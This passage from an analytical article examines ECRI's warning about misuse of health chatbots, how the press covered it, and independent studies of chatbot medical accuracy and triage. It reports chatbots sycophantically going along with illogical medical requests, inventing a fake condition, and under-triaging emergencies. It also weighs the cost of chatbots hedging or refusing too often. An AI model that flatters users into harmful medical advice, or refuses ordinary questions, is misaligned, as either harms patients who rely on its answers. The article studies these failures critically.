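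Misconnected tubing is a good example. The common Luer-lock connector fits lines with different purposes, so a tired nurse can attach a feeding tube to a line into a vein. Connectors made to the newer ENFit standard prevent this mistake because they fit only other feeding connectors. Schabacker similarly argued in Becker's Hospital Review's *ECRI: 4 factors fueling preventable harm* that systems should work for people rather than the other way around. The article gives the example of infusion pump programming errors, which a hospital might solve by redesigning a screen in its electronic records.

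Telling people to scrutinize a chatbot's answers counts as training by this standard, and it is weak training because many users will never hear the advice. On the chatbot page of the brief, ECRI asks users to take care but makes no specific demand of the companies that develop chatbots. It is more direct with other industries. It challenges manufacturers and government agencies to keep defective products off the market, asks makers of diabetes devices to give users clear safety information, and insists that device makers supply complete, validated cleaning instructions.

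ECRI has a reasonable defense, because its principle concerns fixes that eliminate a hazard, and no known fix eliminates wrong answers from LLMs. Developers could still make dangerous answers rarer by rewarding models for admitting uncertainty, as Kalai and colleagues propose. They could also design a chatbot to ask which pump the nurse is using, link to the manufacturer's instructions, or mention the warning signs of a clot even when the patient suggests a pulled muscle.

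If these changes make a chatbot hedge or decline too often, it loses much of the usefulness that ECRI acknowledges, and people may switch to one that simply answers. But a developer can make a change once and reach every user of its product, including the patient with the swollen calf on Sunday evening, whom governance committees and training courses can't help.

ECRI may ask more of developers in its full report for members on all ten hazards, which, according to the press release, includes steps for both "organizations and industry". In the March report, ECRI also tells hospitals to work with AI developers after incidents. When the American Hospital Association summarized the 14 recommendations in *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis*, it kept the advice on reporting errors but left out the part about developers.

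The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, was more explicit about sharing responsibility. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA assigned distinct responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and healthcare organizations, arguing that protecting patients requires each to be accountable for its part. However, the AMA's brief covers clinical AI, and the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can argue that its product was never meant for clinical use.

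## How the warning was received and how it compares with independent studies

Health trade publications reported ECRI's warning within days, though most added little to the press release. Over the following months, independent researchers published error rates, which ECRI's public documents do not include.

### From "misuse" to "dangerous chatbots"

24x7 and TechNation, magazines for people who maintain hospital equipment, reprinted the press release almost word for word, as did RT Magazine, which covers respiratory therapy. Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard* also followed it closely. The articles therefore repeat the same few wrong chatbot answers without adding evidence.

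ECRI ranked the misuse of chatbots, but several headlines left out the word "misuse". *Dangerous AI Chatbots Top ECRI's 2026 List of Tech Hazards* (Wicklund, 2026) kept ECRI's wording in the article but not in the headline. The headline of Southwick's interview with Schabacker called chatbots the "most dangerous healthcare hazard", although ECRI ranks only technology hazards. In *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Care*, Pennic (2026) wrote that the electrode advice "would cause severe patient burns", whereas ECRI described a risk of burns.

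TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* wrongly put healthcare messages on ChatGPT at nearly 2 million a week. That is OpenAI's figure for messages about health insurance alone, and the weekly total for all healthcare messages is in the billions.

The wording matters to a hospital deciding how to respond, because a ban makes sense if chatbots are dangerous in themselves, whereas misuse calls for training and a list of permitted uses. Schabacker clearly meant misuse. "We don't want to demonize chatbots for medical use," he told Southwick, adding that they could become very useful. Blum, writing for the Association of Health Care Journalists, quoted him as saying that chatbots had not "suddenly turned dangerous". The Betsy Lehman Center, the Massachusetts patient safety agency, also told its readers that ECRI does not claim chatbots are inherently dangerous.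 Both accounts draw on ECRI's webcast, which may be why they are more careful.

Schabacker overstated one point when he told Southwick that people with a medical background had "definitely not" developed these chatbots. By April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?*, OpenAI was working with more than 250 practicing physicians to improve its model's health answers, and Meta said it had worked with over 1,000 on training data.

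### Would health-branded chatbots be safer?

The journalist Jennifer Bresnick extended ECRI's warning in DHInsights' *Misuse of AI chatbots tops 2026's health tech risk list* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon were promoting health services with extra privacy and security, but the services ran on the same models that had made serious errors. She argued that this could make harm more likely, especially among people who can't afford health coverage and turn to cheap AI tools instead.

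The argument is plausible, because a health label may make people more willing to act on an answer. But a company can build protections into a health product. TechTarget reports that Amazon's assistant automatically connects patients to clinical care if they describe urgent symptoms. Such products could increase or reduce harm, depending on how much safer their answers are and how much more people trust them. Bresnick gives no data on either.

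### Replies from companies and the argument about access

A web search found no reply to ECRI from an AI company and no critic who disputed the ranking. Asked about other research, Anthropic told The Washington Post that its usage policy requires a qualified professional to review AI-assisted content or decisions in medical diagnosis and patient care. ECRI gives similar advice. OpenAI and Google declined to comment for the Post's article, which the Inquirer also carried.

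Some physicians and patient advocates stress access to care, although they were discussing chatbots generally, not responding to ECRI. In Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI to decode their medical results*, Laura Adams, a senior adviser to the National Academy of Medicine, argues that the alternative to a chatbot may be no care at all. The patient activist Dave deBronkart wants to teach people to use chatbots better instead of keeping them "ignorant". Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, says in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) that the advice is much better than nothing and better than a second cousin's.

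Many users, though, would otherwise see a doctor. The Inquirer cites a West Health and Gallup survey of about 5,600 US adults, which estimated that 14 million people had skipped seeing a provider because of information they got from AI. Some of those visits may have been unnecessary, and the survey doesn't show how many people were harmed. Scientific American describes one reported death, of a 75-year-old Seattle man with a treatable leukemia. He reportedly refused treatment because AI-generated evidence wrongly suggested that he had a rare complication.

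### How often chatbots gave bad answers in tests

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. *BMJ Open* published the results in April 2026. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*, the questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The researchers called an answer problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm.

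By that standard, CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports, 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic and 19.6% highly so. These figures shouldn't be read as error rates for everyday questions, because the researchers picked subjects prone to misinformation and worded the questions to push chatbots toward bad advice, which they acknowledge may have inflated the result. One question was how much raw milk to drink for health benefits. People do ask such questions, though, and ECRI's staff had warned about questions that contain a false assumption.

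Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. This is worrying because patients are more likely to ask open-ended questions than ones with a fixed set of possible answers. The chatbots declined to answer only twice, which fits ECRI's complaint that they always provide an answer. But refusing would often have been wrong, because a question such as "Does 5G cause cancer?" should be answered with a plain no.

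The Inquirer describes two other results that support ECRI's account of sycophancy and hallucination. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine*, chatbots initially complied with up to 100% of illogical medical requests. In 2024, researchers invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" and put fake papers about it online, one of which said it was entirely made up. Within weeks, chatbots were mentioning the condition to users who described their symptoms.

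Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, tested how well 21 general-purpose LLMs reason through 29 published cases. They revealed each case in stages, starting with age, sex and symptoms and later adding examination findings and laboratory results. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the information. But they failed more than 80% of the time at the earlier step of producing an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms.

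The second figure may sound worse than it is. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* plots each model's accuracy in five areas on a radar chart and calculates an overall score from the area of the resulting pentagon. If the score is the share of the full pentagon that a model fills, a model with 20% accuracy on differential diagnosis and perfect accuracy in the other four areas would score (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.2) / 5 = 68%. GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored 78%, so they probably earned partial credit for many lists of possible diagnoses that the researchers counted as failures.

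An incomplete list can still be dangerous if it omits a condition that needs urgent care. A patient typing symptoms into a phone is also at the early stage, where the models did worst, and has no examination or test results to add.

### What people get out of a chatbot

In both of these studies, researchers wrote the questions. A team led by the Oxford Internet Institute instead tested how well ordinary people do with a chatbot's help, in a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. According to Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the team gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios from a set of ten and randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or a source of their choice, typically a search engine.

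| Who worked on the scenario | Condition identified | Appropriate next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot alone, given the full scenario | 95% | 56% |
| Participant talking to a chatbot | 34% | 44% |

The participants with chatbots did no better than those using their usual sources. Many left out facts that the chatbot needed. Riddle describes two users with the same scenario, which involved a life-threatening condition. One mentioned "the worst headache I've ever had" and was advised to go to the emergency room. The other didn't use those words, and the chatbot suggested aspirin and staying home.

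These results complicate ECRI's idea of misuse. The problem lay largely in how people used the chatbots, but people who leave out a symptom because they don't know it matters aren't being careless. Verifying the answer, as ECRI advises, also doesn't correct the question unless the user checks with a clinician who asks about the missing symptom. Lin concludes that chatbots must get much better at asking questions. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, asks whether Britain's National Health Service should teach people to use commercial chatbots, even though it has no obvious mandate to do so.

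If people do about equally well with a chatbot or a search engine, replacing a search with a chatbot may not add much risk. But the participants were acting out scenarios, and someone with real symptoms might give more detail or trust the answer more. OpenAI told NPR that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns.

### The disputed test of ChatGPT Health

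ECRI left ChatGPT Health out of its tests, but researchers at Mount Sinai in New York evaluated it within weeks of its January 2026 launch. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* explains that three physicians set the correct level of urgency for 60 written cases. The team then ran 16 variations of each case, changing details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses.

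ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies, and more urgent care than needed in 65% of non-urgent cases. It also displayed its suicide-crisis alert less reliably when a user had described a method of self-harm than when the risk was lower. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company designed the product for conversations with follow-up questions, not for one-off answers to a single message, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026).

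Later work gives that objection some support. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 52% rests on only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). Each case had 16 variations, for 64 responses in total. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of them, 28 of which were for asthma.

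The original prompt also required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters and not ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the 60 cases, without the variations, on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They changed the wording of the case, the form of the answer, or both.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
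| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Letter, under the original rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The same models missed between a sixth and a half of the emergencies, depending on the format. In the patient-style version with free-text answers, every "miss" was advice to get same-day care, which the graders scored as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". Many answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The clinician who audited a sample disagreed that the asthma cases had to count as emergencies.

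This weakens the 52% figure considerably, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test the product because it was unavailable in Australia, where they work. They acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how graders scored it. Their work also doesn't address the suicide alerts, which may be the more serious finding.

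The results are also relevant to Bresnick's argument. On the 60 basic cases with the original prompt, ChatGPT Health got 80.0% right, compared with 81.8% for the six general models. The health product showed no advantage in triage, so people may act on more wrong answers if they trust it more, though these tests didn't measure trust.

### Whether the older results apply to current models

The *BMJ Open* audit tested chatbots from early 2025, and the newest models named in the Mass General Brigham results, GPT-5 and Grok 4, are also out of date. Newer models generally did better in the Mass General Brigham test, so the older error rates probably overstate how often current chatbots fail on the same questions. The Oxford result may stay relevant for longer because it depends on what people think to tell the chatbot as well as on the model, though a chatbot that asked better questions could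 still change the result.

One small study, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, tested later models on a narrow subject, an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist. It found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers, four each from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. The reviewers judged no answer potentially harmful. This looks much better than the *BMJ Open* result, but the two studies' questions were too different to show how much of the gap comes from progress in the models. The results do suggest that the choice of chatbot matters, a point missing from ECRI's generic warning.

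Triage remains an important weak point. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. *ELICITED* (2026) tested whether models give any warning when they badly underestimate urgency, such as by placing a patient from one of the two most urgent categories in one of the two least urgent. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they made such errors.

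Schabacker's complaint that chatbots don't hedge may therefore be out of date for some models, though a lower confidence rating helps a patient only if the chatbot displays it or acts on it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 37% of free-text answers asked the patient at least one direct question, which also fits poorly with ECRI's description of a chatbot that always supplies an answer.

### Where AI has helped

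The strongest favorable evidence comes from clinics where a professional stays in charge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. About half of the clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that ran in the background of the electronic record and checked their notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. It showed green for no concern, yellow for optional advice, and red for a warning that clinicians had to read before continuing, but they made every final decision themselves.

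Independent physicians reviewed records from both groups and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, or about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. Because they judged written records, better note-taking could account for some of the reduction in errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, which made the underlying model.

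AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI has since superseded, but it is not the kind of product ECRI warned about. Penda gave it local guidelines and examples of when to raise an alarm. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to request advice, and they often ignored the advice even when it was correct. The benefit seems to have depended on these design choices as much as on the model, and ChatGPT on a nurse's phone does not include them.

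Purpose-built tools for patients have also done well. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study by Cotte and colleagues in which a symptom-assessment platform reduced patients' uncertainty and led them to use care more appropriately. The study looked at the care people actually sought as well as the care they intended to seek. This is valuable because, as *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports, research on chatbots for self-triage relies largely on intentions.

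Adam Rodman, a physician at Harvard Medical School who studies AI, discourages people from using chatbots to triage emergencies but told NPR that they are useful just before or after seeing a doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested their use before an appointment. The study, offered to 5,960 US adults on the Google Health app, compared a chatbot given minimal instructions with two versions of an AI agent designed to prepare people for a visit. Users of the agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive but gave the basic chatbot similarly high marks for medical safety.
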